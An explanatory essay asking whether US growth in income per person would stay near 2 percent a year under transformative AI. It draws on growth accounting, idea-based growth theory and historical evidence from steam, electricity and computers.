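# Would economic growth stay near 2 percent a year under transformative AI?

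## What does the forecast of 2 percent growth claim?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the United States it has been unusually steady, with income per person rising by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence will change that. AI capability is rising fast, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, describe how testers have had to keep writing harder benchmarks as AI systems matched human performance on one task after another. But GDP growth has hardly changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) contrasts AI researchers and company heads, who expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, with economists whose papers project output only 4 percent higher by 2040. *The economic alignment problem of artificial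 intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios for world growth, which range from 2.19 percent a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 percent, based on work by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks such rates could arrive by the end of this decade.

Some of this gap is a real dispute about how economies work. Some of it comes from people using one word for several quantities.

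### Three different growth rates

Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, corrected for price changes. The 2 percent forecast is based on GDP per person, which is real GDP divided by population. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr put growth in GDP per person at about 1.9 percent a year between 1870 and 2024. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) rounds this to 2 percent. The small difference compounds over those 154 years, so that GDP per person rises about eighteenfold at 1.9 percent and twenty-one-fold at 2 percent.

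Total US GDP has grown faster than that because the population has also grown. If GDP per person grows at rate *g* and population at rate *n*, total GDP grows at (1 + *g*)(1 + *n*) − 1, which is close to *g* + *n* when both rates are small. The United States had a little under 40 million people in 1870 and about 340 million in 2024, an increase of roughly 1.4 percent a year. With GDP per person growing 1.9 percent a year, total GDP therefore grew about 3.3 percent a year.

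News reports almost always give growth in total output. For example, *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), from the Russian financial service MFD.RU, reports that US real GDP rose 2.1 percent in 2025. If the population grew by half a percent that year, income per person rose by about 1.6 percent. By contrast, *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, raises the prospect of a shrinking world population, in which case total output would grow more slowly than income per person.

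Most forecasts of very fast growth refer to world output, which combines rich countries at the technological frontier with poorer ones that are catching up. World output can therefore speed up without anything new happening in the United States. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses 2.07 percent a year as the historical trend for global GDP, which is easily confused with the similar American per-person figure. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so 2 extra percentage points of American growth would directly add only about half a point to world growth.

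Small differences between growth rates matter because growth compounds. An economy growing at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | An income of 100 after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 164 |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 339 |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 1,083 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | about 70,600 |

Even at 2 percent growth, the bottom of this range, a person who starts work at 25 sees average income double by the age of 60.

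### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a new technology makes an economy 20 percent more productive, and firms take ten years to adopt it. If the gain is spread evenly, it adds about 1.8 percentage points to growth in each of those years (1.2 to the power of one tenth is 1.018). An economy that would have grown at 2 percent a year grows at a little under 4 percent for a decade, then returns to 2 percent. An income of 100 reaches 146 after ten years instead of 122, and 197 after twenty-five years instead of 164. Income stays 20 percent higher than it would have been, which economists call a level effect.

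With a growth effect, annual growth stays 1.8 points higher permanently. The same income then reaches about 259 after twenty-five years. After fifty years it reaches about 670, compared with 323 under the one-time gain.

For the first ten years, these cases look identical in the data. A decade of growth near 4 percent could be the beginning of a permanently faster economy or the effect of one large improvement spreading through it. Growth statistics alone can't distinguish the two, so one has to look at the technology, as Baily and colleagues do with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while workplaces were installing it, and the extra growth ended once everyone had electric light. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and factories reorganized around it, so one level effect overlapped with the next. The compound microscope made research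 itself more efficient, which can raise growth for much longer. Baily and colleagues think that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They add that the 2 percent trend already includes the effects of earlier information technology, which are fading, so AI has to more than replace them before growth rises at all.

It follows that AI could contribute a great deal and growth could still stay where it is. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones calls this the "business as usual" scenario, in which AI is the latest great idea that keeps the economy growing at its old rate. (Why growth has been so steady through earlier inventions is a question of its own.)

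The distinction also helps in reading forecasts, because in conversation a forecast about the level of output can sound nearly the same as one about its growth rate. An economist who says that AI will make output 4 percent higher by 2040 is describing a level, which works out to about 0.3 points of extra growth a year from 2026. Wynne and Derr regard an extra 0.3 points a year for a decade as a reasonable scenario, and calculate that it would raise GDP per person in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars. Someone who expects AI to add 4 *points* to annual growth is predicting that after twenty-five years the economy will be more than two and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been.

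### Transformative AI, AGI and the intelligence explosion

One common definition of transformative AI depends on another economic term, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Nobody observes it directly. RAND, the American research organization, describes it as the residual, meaning the growth left over after accounting for increases in hours worked and in the capital stock. In the usual formula, with labor receiving about 70 percent of income:

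growth of TFP = growth of output − 0.7 × growth of labor − 0.3 × growth of capital

If output grows 3 percent, hours 1 percent and capital 3 percent, more labor and capital explain 1.6 percentage points of the growth and TFP explains the other 1.4. Separating these contributions is useful when companies are investing heavily. A country that builds many data centers may produce more per worker simply because each worker has more equipment, and RAND cautions that such investment does not always lead to sustained gains in efficiency.

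According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical rate. If that rate is about 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. This definition nearly rules out 2 percent growth under transformative AI, regardless of the evidence. With TFP growing at 3 percent or more, GDP per person could keep growing at 2 percent only if people worked much less or let the capital stock run down.

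A looser definition is AI with economic effects at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. This leaves more room for 2 percent growth, since the Industrial Revolution took generations, and a change of the same size over the same time need not produce a jump in any one decade. Definitions based on what the machines can do leave the most room. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked economists at their 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase of Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. It means millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The economists then had to work out what would follow, including how fast the economy would grow. The forecast of 2 percent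 is a serious candidate only under this kind of definition or the Industrial Revolution one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. Many people who use the term leave out physical work. Wladawsky-Berger, for instance, describes AGI as matching human abilities across just about all *cognitive* tasks, while Jones asks what happens if AI handles the cognitive tasks and AI with advanced robots handles the physical ones. The difference matters a lot for growth, because an AGI that can't do physical work can design a house, but somebody still has to build it. Another RAND study associates AGI with agents that perform tasks autonomously at least as well as humans and can also replicate themselves. Replication matters because a workforce that can be copied grows as fast as people are willing to pay for copies, unlike a human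 workforce.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up. The idea predates current AI systems. Aghion, Jones and Jones cite a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good when discussing the "singularity", a related idea. Wynne and Derr use "singularity" to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and rapid, unpredictable change follows.

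The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects both an intelligence explosion and 2 percent growth. He may be wrong, but the two forecasts don't contradict each other. GDP measures what an economy produces and sells, so predicting its growth from what machines can do requires further assumptions about robots, factories, laws and what people want to buy.

### The threshold for explosive growth

At the other end of the debate, the standard definition of explosive growth comes from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). It is growth about ten times what is typical in today's most advanced economies, with the world's real output in some year exceeding 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then recovered to 95, growth in the recovery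 year would be 36 percent, but the year would not count because output would still be below its old peak. Erdil and Besiroglu also require that the figures come from statistical agencies working at least as well as those of rich countries today, with new products included. A world that felt transformed while its measured output grew slowly would therefore not qualify. They took the 30 percent figure from earlier work by Tom Davidson, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

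Growth could fall between 2 and 30 percent, a possibility that people on both sides tend to forget. If American income per person grew at 6 percent a year for twenty years, the 2 percent forecast would be badly wrong, but growth would not have been explosive. Several of the more careful projections fall in this middle range. In the simulations on Jones's slides, the growth rates marked on the charts run from 2 to 13 percent, depending on how fast machines improve and how many tasks they can take over. Evidence against explosive growth is therefore not automatically evidence for 2 percent, or vice versa.

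### What would count against the forecast

One quarter of fast growth would not contradict the forecast. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that total US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent between July and September 2026. GDP rose 1.1 percent over those three months, which would amount to 4.3 percent if the pace lasted a full year. Quarterly rates vary widely. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's page *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists annual rates of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 0.5 percent in the fourth, and 2.5 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. Over the four quarters to September 2026, GDP grew about 2.4 percent.

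The Bureau also revises the figures after publication. Its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), and a single revision raised it by 0.9 points, partly because of new data on software prices. Revisions lowered the estimate for the last quarter of 2025 from 1.4 percent to 0.5 percent.

US productivity growth has risen from about 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), the economist Chad Syverson observes that the rise began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy, so something else probably started it, but that AI becomes a more plausible driver the longer the rise continues. Ten years at the higher rate would leave productivity about 7 percent above the old path. That would be a welcome gain, but it would still be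 consistent with what people mean when they forecast 2 percent growth.

By a rough calculation, a small rise in long-run growth could take more than a decade to detect. Suppose growth in a typical year misses its long-run average by about 2 points. The average of ten years then has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points (2 divided by the square root of 10). A rise from 2 to 2.7 percent is barely larger than that margin, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance. A rise to 5 percent is a 3-point increase, nearly five times the margin, and would become clear much sooner, though one would want more than two or three good years as evidence, because good years tend to come in runs.

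GDP per person growing at perhaps 4 or 5 percent a year for most of a decade would count against the 2 percent forecast, while a decade averaging 2.5 percent would be little evidence either way. The growth has to be measured from a normal year rather than the bottom of a slump, because the United States has had stretches of growth faster than 2 percent before, above all during the recovery from the Great Depression and the Second World War.

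The forecast also needs a time frame. Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, predicts that AI's effect on total growth will be modest "for a decade or two". Events could refute that by the 2040s. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will eventually speed up growth, but expects the tasks that machines still cannot do to delay this. Both could be right, and ten more years of 2 percent growth would not refute either. The claim that growth will stay near 2 percent *whatever* AI becomes able to do is much stronger. A single decade at 4 percent would count heavily against it, even if growth then fell back to its old rate.

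## Why has growth stayed near 2 percent since 1870?

GDP per person in the United States was about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 prices. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) plots the years in between on a ratio scale, where steady growth appears as a straight line. The series stays so close to a line rising 2 percent a year that most recessions barely show. In an earlier paper, Jones imagined an economist in 1929 extending the trend since 1880 to 1987. That forecast would have missed by about 5 percent, despite the Depression, a world war and the arrival of computers.

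Over shorter periods growth has varied more, as Jones's figures show.

| Period | Growth of US GDP per person, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |
| Whole period, 1870–2007 | 2.03 |

At 1.76 percent growth, income doubles in about 40 years, and at 2.5 percent it doubles in 28. Some of the difference between the two rates comes from how growth is measured. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) points out that the figures since 1929 use better price indexes and count some intellectual investment as output. The starting year matters too. The blog Nintil calculates average growth of 1.95 percent since 1870 but 1.76 percent since 1800, which implies about 1.4 percent a year between 1800 and 1870.

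The largest departure from the trend line came in the Great Depression. GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, according to Jones, and total output fell by about a quarter in the official series. Income had passed its old peak by 1939, but ten years of 2 percent growth would have put it more than 20 percent above that peak. The Second World War closed the gap and pushed income above the line for a while, as total output grew by over 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943. By the end of the 1940s, the economy was growing steadily again, near the trend line.

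The series has also drifted below the line since about 2005, and the gap has not closed. Jones's average of 2.03 percent stops in 2007, while Wynne and Derr's average of about 1.9 percent runs to 2024. Both averages can be right only if growth from 2007 to 2024 was near 1 percent a year. Seventeen years at that pace would leave income about 15 percent below a 2 percent line, which appears as only a slight bend on a chart covering a twentyfold rise.

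Other rich countries have grown less steadily than the United States, which is part of the reason economists show the American trend line so often. Britain was substantially richer than the United States early in the twentieth century but poorer by 1929, so the two can't have followed the same line. Fernald and Jones report that Japan's GDP per person reached 86 percent of the American level in 1995 and then slipped to 75 percent. They find this hard to explain because, in standard growth theory, an economy should eventually recover from a financial crisis. Western Europe and the United States together still averaged 1.94 percent growth a year from 1900 to 2006, so 2 percent is a fair description of the rich world as a group.

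### More researchers, harder ideas

The leading explanation begins with a difference between ideas and other goods. A new tractor helps one farmer, but a better way of growing wheat can help every farmer at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, and people have to find them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writes the result as a product:

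economic growth = research productivity × research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured both terms for the US economy. They measured effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth did not rise with it, so research productivity, meaning TFP growth per unit of effort, fell by a factor of 41.

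An economy-wide average could hide a pattern in which research becomes less productive within each field while new fields keep opening, so Bloom and colleagues looked at single technologies. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's Law), but in the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) find that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working paper, they also find that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined.

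"Harder to find" depends on the yardstick, though. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed *percentage* improvement, which is a bigger absolute step in a richer economy. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why that should be the benchmark. The answer varies by field, and the equation behind the theory shows why. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives it in this form, with units chosen so that no constant is necessary:

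new ideas per year = R^λ × A^φ

- *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity it makes possible.
- *R* is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) describes how much additional researchers contribute. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Above 0 they help, and below 0 they make the next discovery harder.

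Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas, R^λ / A^(1 − φ). This rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth of ideas = λ × growth of researchers / (1 − φ)

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. Research produces growth within the model, but the long-run rate depends on growth in the population that supplies researchers, which the model takes as given. Any φ below 1 makes percentage gains harder over time. Jones finds that the American data fit λ = 1 and φ of about −2, which means that even absolute gains have become harder. For computer chips, his estimate implies a φ of about 0.8, so absolute gains there became easier, which gives some support to the objection about yardsticks.

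Suppose research effort grows 4 percent a year, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Ideas then grow at 4 / 3, or about 1.3 percent a year. After a year of this growth, the same percentage gain takes about 4 percent more research (1.013 cubed is roughly 1.04), so the 4 percent increase in research effort is just enough to keep the growth rate constant. Jones compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is.

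### Why 2 percent may already need help

Ideas account for only part of the 2 percent. Jones (2021) divides American growth since the 1950s roughly as follows.

| Source of growth | Points per year |
|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| A larger population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |

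Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the third row is especially uncertain because it rests largely on estimates of how much the economy gained as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. The first four sources of growth all have limits. For example, years of schooling and the share of workers in research can't keep rising forever. Each of the four raises the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate, but the gains are spread over so many decades that they look like permanent growth. Once they run out, only population growth remains. Jones calculates that with a labor force growing 1 percent a year, living standards would then rise by about 0.3 percent a year.

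Some of the slowdown has probably begun. Average schooling in the United States has leveled off for people born since the 1970s. The number of American researchers grew 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. By the formula above, that decline would eventually lower idea growth from 1.1 to 0.7 percent. Birth rates in rich countries are already too low to sustain their populations without immigration. The model implies that living standards would stop rising if the number of researchers shrank forever.

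Other forces could raise growth. Americans use ideas from everywhere, and when Jones adds China and Russia to the rich countries, growth in the number of researchers slows only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. It is unclear, though, how much Chinese research advances the frontier rather than catching up with it. The world has fewer than 10 million researchers among more than 7 billion people. Jones estimates that bringing in talent from China, India and other developing countries could add 0.2 to 0.4 points of growth a year for a century. Ending the barriers that keep women out of invention could add up to 0.3 points in the United States. These gains are sizable, but they don't replace everything in the table.

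Continued 2 percent growth may itself depend on major new technologies such as AI. Jones bases the "business as usual" scenario in his February 2026 slides on the possibility that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from slowing. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) explained that an economy with only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have run into diminishing returns. AI might likewise keep the 2 percent trend going for another 50 years. He regards this as the pessimistic view and expects AI to bring profound changes over 25 years.

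The suggestion is difficult to test because nobody can observe an American economy that never got electricity. The record is consistent with it, since growth slowed after 1973, recovered in the late 1990s as information technology spread, and then slowed again. But the suggestion doesn't explain why AI would add just enough growth to offset the decline in older sources. If those sources are fading toward 0.3 percent a year, AI would eventually have to add about 1.7 points a year to keep growth at 2 percent, far more than the extra 0.3 points in Wynne and Derr's scenario. Someone who expects 2 percent growth for the rest of the century may therefore be expecting a large contribution from AI.

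### Why the two trends cancel

Growth has barely changed despite a huge rise in research effort and a huge fall in research productivity, and this is partly a matter of arithmetic. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as growth divided by effort, so if effort rises 23-fold and growth stays the same, productivity must fall 23-fold. They found that the additional effort produced no additional growth. Ideas getting harder to find would explain this, but so would researchers duplicating each other's work, or spending that never affects TFP (their measure of effort includes money spent on films and music). The data can't easily separate these explanations. For example, a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.5 gives the same long-run growth as Jones's values, because only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ matters.

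The idea equation also stabilizes growth. If researchers have a lucky decade, the stock of ideas grows faster than usual, new ideas become harder to find, and growth falls back. With Jones's values, a change of one percentage point in the growth of research effort changes long-run idea growth by only a third of a point. If effort grew 3 to 5 percent a year, idea growth would settle between 1.0 and 1.7 percent. The adjustment is slow. If ideas are growing 2 percent a year and the long-run rate drops to 1 percent, idea growth takes about 14 years to fall to 1.5 percent.

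That explains the steadiness of growth better than its rate. Schooling, women's entry into paid work and the expansion of research each had their own causes and timing, and nothing in the model makes one begin as another ends, so some of the steadiness may be luck. Fernald and Jones warn that steady growth in the past does not show that the economy is in a steady state.

### The last 10,000 years

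Two percent growth is recent. Jones gives these estimates for Western Europe and the United States combined, based on the work of the historian Angus Maddison.

| Period | Income per person, percent a year | Population, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 |

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looks at total world output over 10,000 years. The growth rate of output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. A simple curve called a power law fits the series well, and extending it gives infinite world output by 2047. Davidson takes the acceleration seriously, though he doesn't take the prediction of infinite output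 literally.

The usual explanation uses the same factors as before, but population now responds to output. In a farming society with a fixed amount of land, a better plow or crop produced more food, and more children survived. The larger population consumed most of the gain, so income per person stayed near subsistence. But it also included more people who might have ideas, so the next improvement came sooner.

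Such a loop speeds up growth only if it is strong enough. Suppose that 1 percent more ideas lets the land support *p* percent more people, and that the number of people finding ideas rises in proportion to the population. In the idea equation, growth then accelerates if λ × *p* is greater than 1 − φ. With modern values of λ and φ, each 1 percent gain in ideas would have to support more than 3 percent more people. That is a large increase, so either the feedback was strong in the past or discoveries then made new ideas harder to find by less than they do today.

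Around 1880 the loop broke in the leading economies. Families began to have fewer children as they became richer, a change known as the demographic transition, so more output no longer led to more people. Davidson argues that this is why growth stopped accelerating and settled at a rate that depended on the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding ideas. The timing differed elsewhere, and world population growth kept rising until the third quarter of the twentieth century, when it reached 1.9 percent a year, according to DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth*. Machines that could replace researchers might restart the loop, because output can buy more machines.

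### How far to trust the early figures

Nobody recorded GDP in the ancient world, so estimates for that period are closer to educated guesses about subsistence than to measurements. DeLong's table, for example, puts world income per person at $130 in 5000 BC and $135 in the year 1. If Maddison's estimate for the year 1 is 30 percent too high, average annual growth over the next thousand years changes by about 0.03 percentage points. That is as large as the growth rate in the table, so it is unknown whether income rose or fell over that millennium.

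The jump in growth after 1820 doesn't depend on such details. Jones's table lists income per person in 1820 as $1,240 in 1990 prices. If income had grown 2 percent a year since 1500, people in 1500 would have lived on about $2 a year, which is impossible. Growth must have been far slower before the Industrial Revolution than after it.

The shape of the acceleration is less certain, and forecasts depend on it. A smooth rise over ten millennia would suggest that growth will speed up again, while a single break from slow to fast growth around 1800 would not. Income growth in the table barely changes between 1000 and 1820, which looks more like a single break, although population growth was already picking up. The data are too poor to establish which shape is right.

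### What 150 steady years can predict

The recent growth record is the better guide to the next few years. Davidson gives it more weight over short periods because the data are newer and more reliable. The record also shows that an impressive technology does not automatically raise the growth rate.

The record is weaker evidence about growth over longer periods. One crude rule for estimating how long a trend will last assumes that the present is a random moment in its life. By this rule, a trend that has lasted 150 years has a 1 in 7 chance of ending within 25 years and an even chance of ending within 150. The rule ignores everything known about population, research or AI, and it doesn't indicate whether growth would rise or fall when the trend ended. But it suggests that 150 years is too short a record to rule out a change this century.

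How well the 2 percent record predicts future growth depends mostly on whether the causes of the steadiness continue. In the idea-based account, growth has been steady because the number of people who find ideas has increased at a moderate pace that did not depend on output. If that number stops growing, or if machines join them in large numbers, the record is no reason to expect 2 percent. Income growth stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 percent a year for the eight centuries before 1820, a far longer record than the American one. An economist in 1820 who knew this would sensibly have forecast more of the same, but growth averaged 1.24 percent a year over the next 80 years.

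## How did steam, electricity and computers change growth?

Steam power accounts for only a small part of the increase in growth after 1820. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy can use, which keep improving and which lead to further inventions. Each took decades after its invention to have its main effect on growth. AI may be another such technology, so it matters how long these delays were, what caused them and how large the eventual gains were.

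### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam power added to Britain's annual growth in output per worker, counting railways as well as the engines in mines and mills.

| Period | Contribution of steam, points per year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
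| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to annual growth peaked between 81 and 101 years after Watt's patent. Over 150 years, these contributions would add up to about 23 percent more output per worker by 1910. By these estimates, steam greatly raised the level of output but never added even half a percentage point to annual growth.

Steam's contribution started so small because steam engines were a small part of the economy. In growth accounting, the contribution of a type of equipment is its share of national income multiplied by its growth rate. Steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year from 1800 to 1830, and at the same rate from 1870 to 1910. In the earlier period, income from steam engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so this growth added about 0.02 percentage points a year. In the later period the share was 2.2 percent,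 and the same growth added 0.09 points. These figures exclude the savings from cheaper steam power, which Crafts counts separately. A technology can therefore spread fast and still add little to total growth while it is a small part of the economy.

Steam power was slow to spread because water power was cheaper for most users. Steam caught up with water only in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. In a Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines needed much less coal than Watt's low-pressure engine, but they also needed better boilers and were not economical in textile mills until the 1840s. The yearly cost per horsepower then fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

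Railways affected growth sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country had built railways worth 30 percent of a year's GDP. Railways supplied 0.26 of the 0.38 percentage points that steam contributed at its peak.

These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) sets an upper limit on spillovers by crediting steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860. That would add 0.22 percentage points a year, which still leaves the total for 1830–1860 just under half a point. The estimates could also be too high, because the method assumes that without steam, investors would not have put their money into anything else.

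### Electricity

Thomas Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879, and the first central power stations in New York and London opened in about 1881. At the turn of the century, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) estimates that factories took until about 1920 to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors.

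The delay had much to do with how factories were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a set of shafts, and belts carried power from them to the machines. A History News Network article on David's paper describes how owners built factories on several floors around the engine, with every belt running at the same speed. At first, many firms added electric motors to this arrangement. Each motor turned one section of shaft and drove a group of machines, so the building and the order of work changed little.

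The larger gains came when engineers put a separate motor on every machine. David and Wright (1999) describe the effects in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through the plant faster. They could also change one department without stopping the whole factory.

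But few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked, and electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, firms built plants around the new layout, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. TFP in American manufacturing had grown less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

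David and Wright credit electricity with only part of this. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years before. Employers therefore had stronger reasons to choose workers carefully, keep them longer and use their time well.

Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to growth across the whole economy from 1899 to 1929, and 0.98 points a year in the 1920s alone. About 0.7 of those 0.98 points came from redesigning factories, and the other 0.3 or so came from more and better electrical equipment. He bases the 0.7 figure on David and Wright's finding that TFP growth rose more in industries that switched more fully to separate motors. The redesign added about 2.4 points a year in manufacturing, which made up around 30 percent of the economy.

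Crafts's figures also imply that GDP per person grew about 2.1 percent a year in the 1920s, compared with 2.0 percent over the full thirty years. Electricity's contribution peaked in that decade, but growth hardly changed, so other sources of growth must have contributed less. This fits Jones's suggestion that great inventions have kept growth from slowing, although one decade is weak evidence for it.

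### Computers

David wrote about factories to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for years while productivity growth slowed, which became known as the Solow paradox. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far from Edison's first bulbs and power stations as people in 1990 were from Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor, which suggested it was too early to be disappointed in computers.

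The acceleration began about five years later. In the paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson says US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth was back at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. Nine years of growth at 3 percent instead of 1.5 percent leave output per hour about 14 percent higher, so the boom raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate.

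Crafts doubts that there was much of a paradox. In his 2003 paper, computers, software and communications equipment account for 0.68 percentage points of annual productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, which is half of the total and more than steam ever contributed. Just under 0.2 points of the difference from steam may come from better price indexes for computers. Total productivity growth was low because the rest of the economy was doing badly. Crafts finds it more puzzling that economists expected so much so soon. Between the early 1990s and 1996–2001, computing's contribution to annual productivity growth rose by 0.9 points, and total productivity growth rose by the same amount. Much of the increase came from the industries that made computers and chips, which were becoming more efficient very quickly.

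Nobody is certain why the boom ended. In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, the American technology-policy think tank ITIF favors the theory that personal computers and the internet had reached nearly everyone who could use them, and that later improvements mattered less. ITIF hopes AI will bring productivity growth back to 2.3 percent a year, the average from 1947 to 2007.

### The productivity J-curve

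The way statisticians measure output can also cause a delay. When a company pays staff to build an office, the office counts as investment and therefore as output. When it pays them to redesign its procedures around a new technology, the accounts record the wages but usually no output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission makes measured productivity too low in a technology's early years and too high later, so the error traces a J-shaped curve.

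Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten employees stop making goods and reorganize the business. The ten then return to production, and the reorganized firm brings in an extra $0.3 million a year.

| Year | Goods sold | Unrecorded investment | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | 0 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
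| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.3 million | 0 | $103,000 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent in the first year and jumps 14 percent in the third, although the firm's underlying efficiency never changes. In the first two years the firm still produces $10 million of value a year, but $1 million of that is reorganization, which the accounts leave out. The additional $0.3 million in the third year is a 15 percent return on the $2 million invested in reorganization.

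Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a similar result for growth rates:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = *h* × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here *h* is the unrecorded investment that accompanies each dollar of recorded investment, and *s* is recorded investment in the technology as a share of output. Suppose *h* is 3, *s* is 1 percent, investment is growing 30 percent a year and the capital stock 10 percent. Measured growth is then 0.6 points too low. If, years later, investment is growing 5 percent a year and the capital stock 15 percent, measured growth is 0.3 points too high. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate.

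Estimating *h* is difficult because nobody records the spending. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the researchers treat part of the difference as unrecorded capital. This method is reasonable but imprecise, since a high share price can also come from monopoly profits or misplaced optimism.

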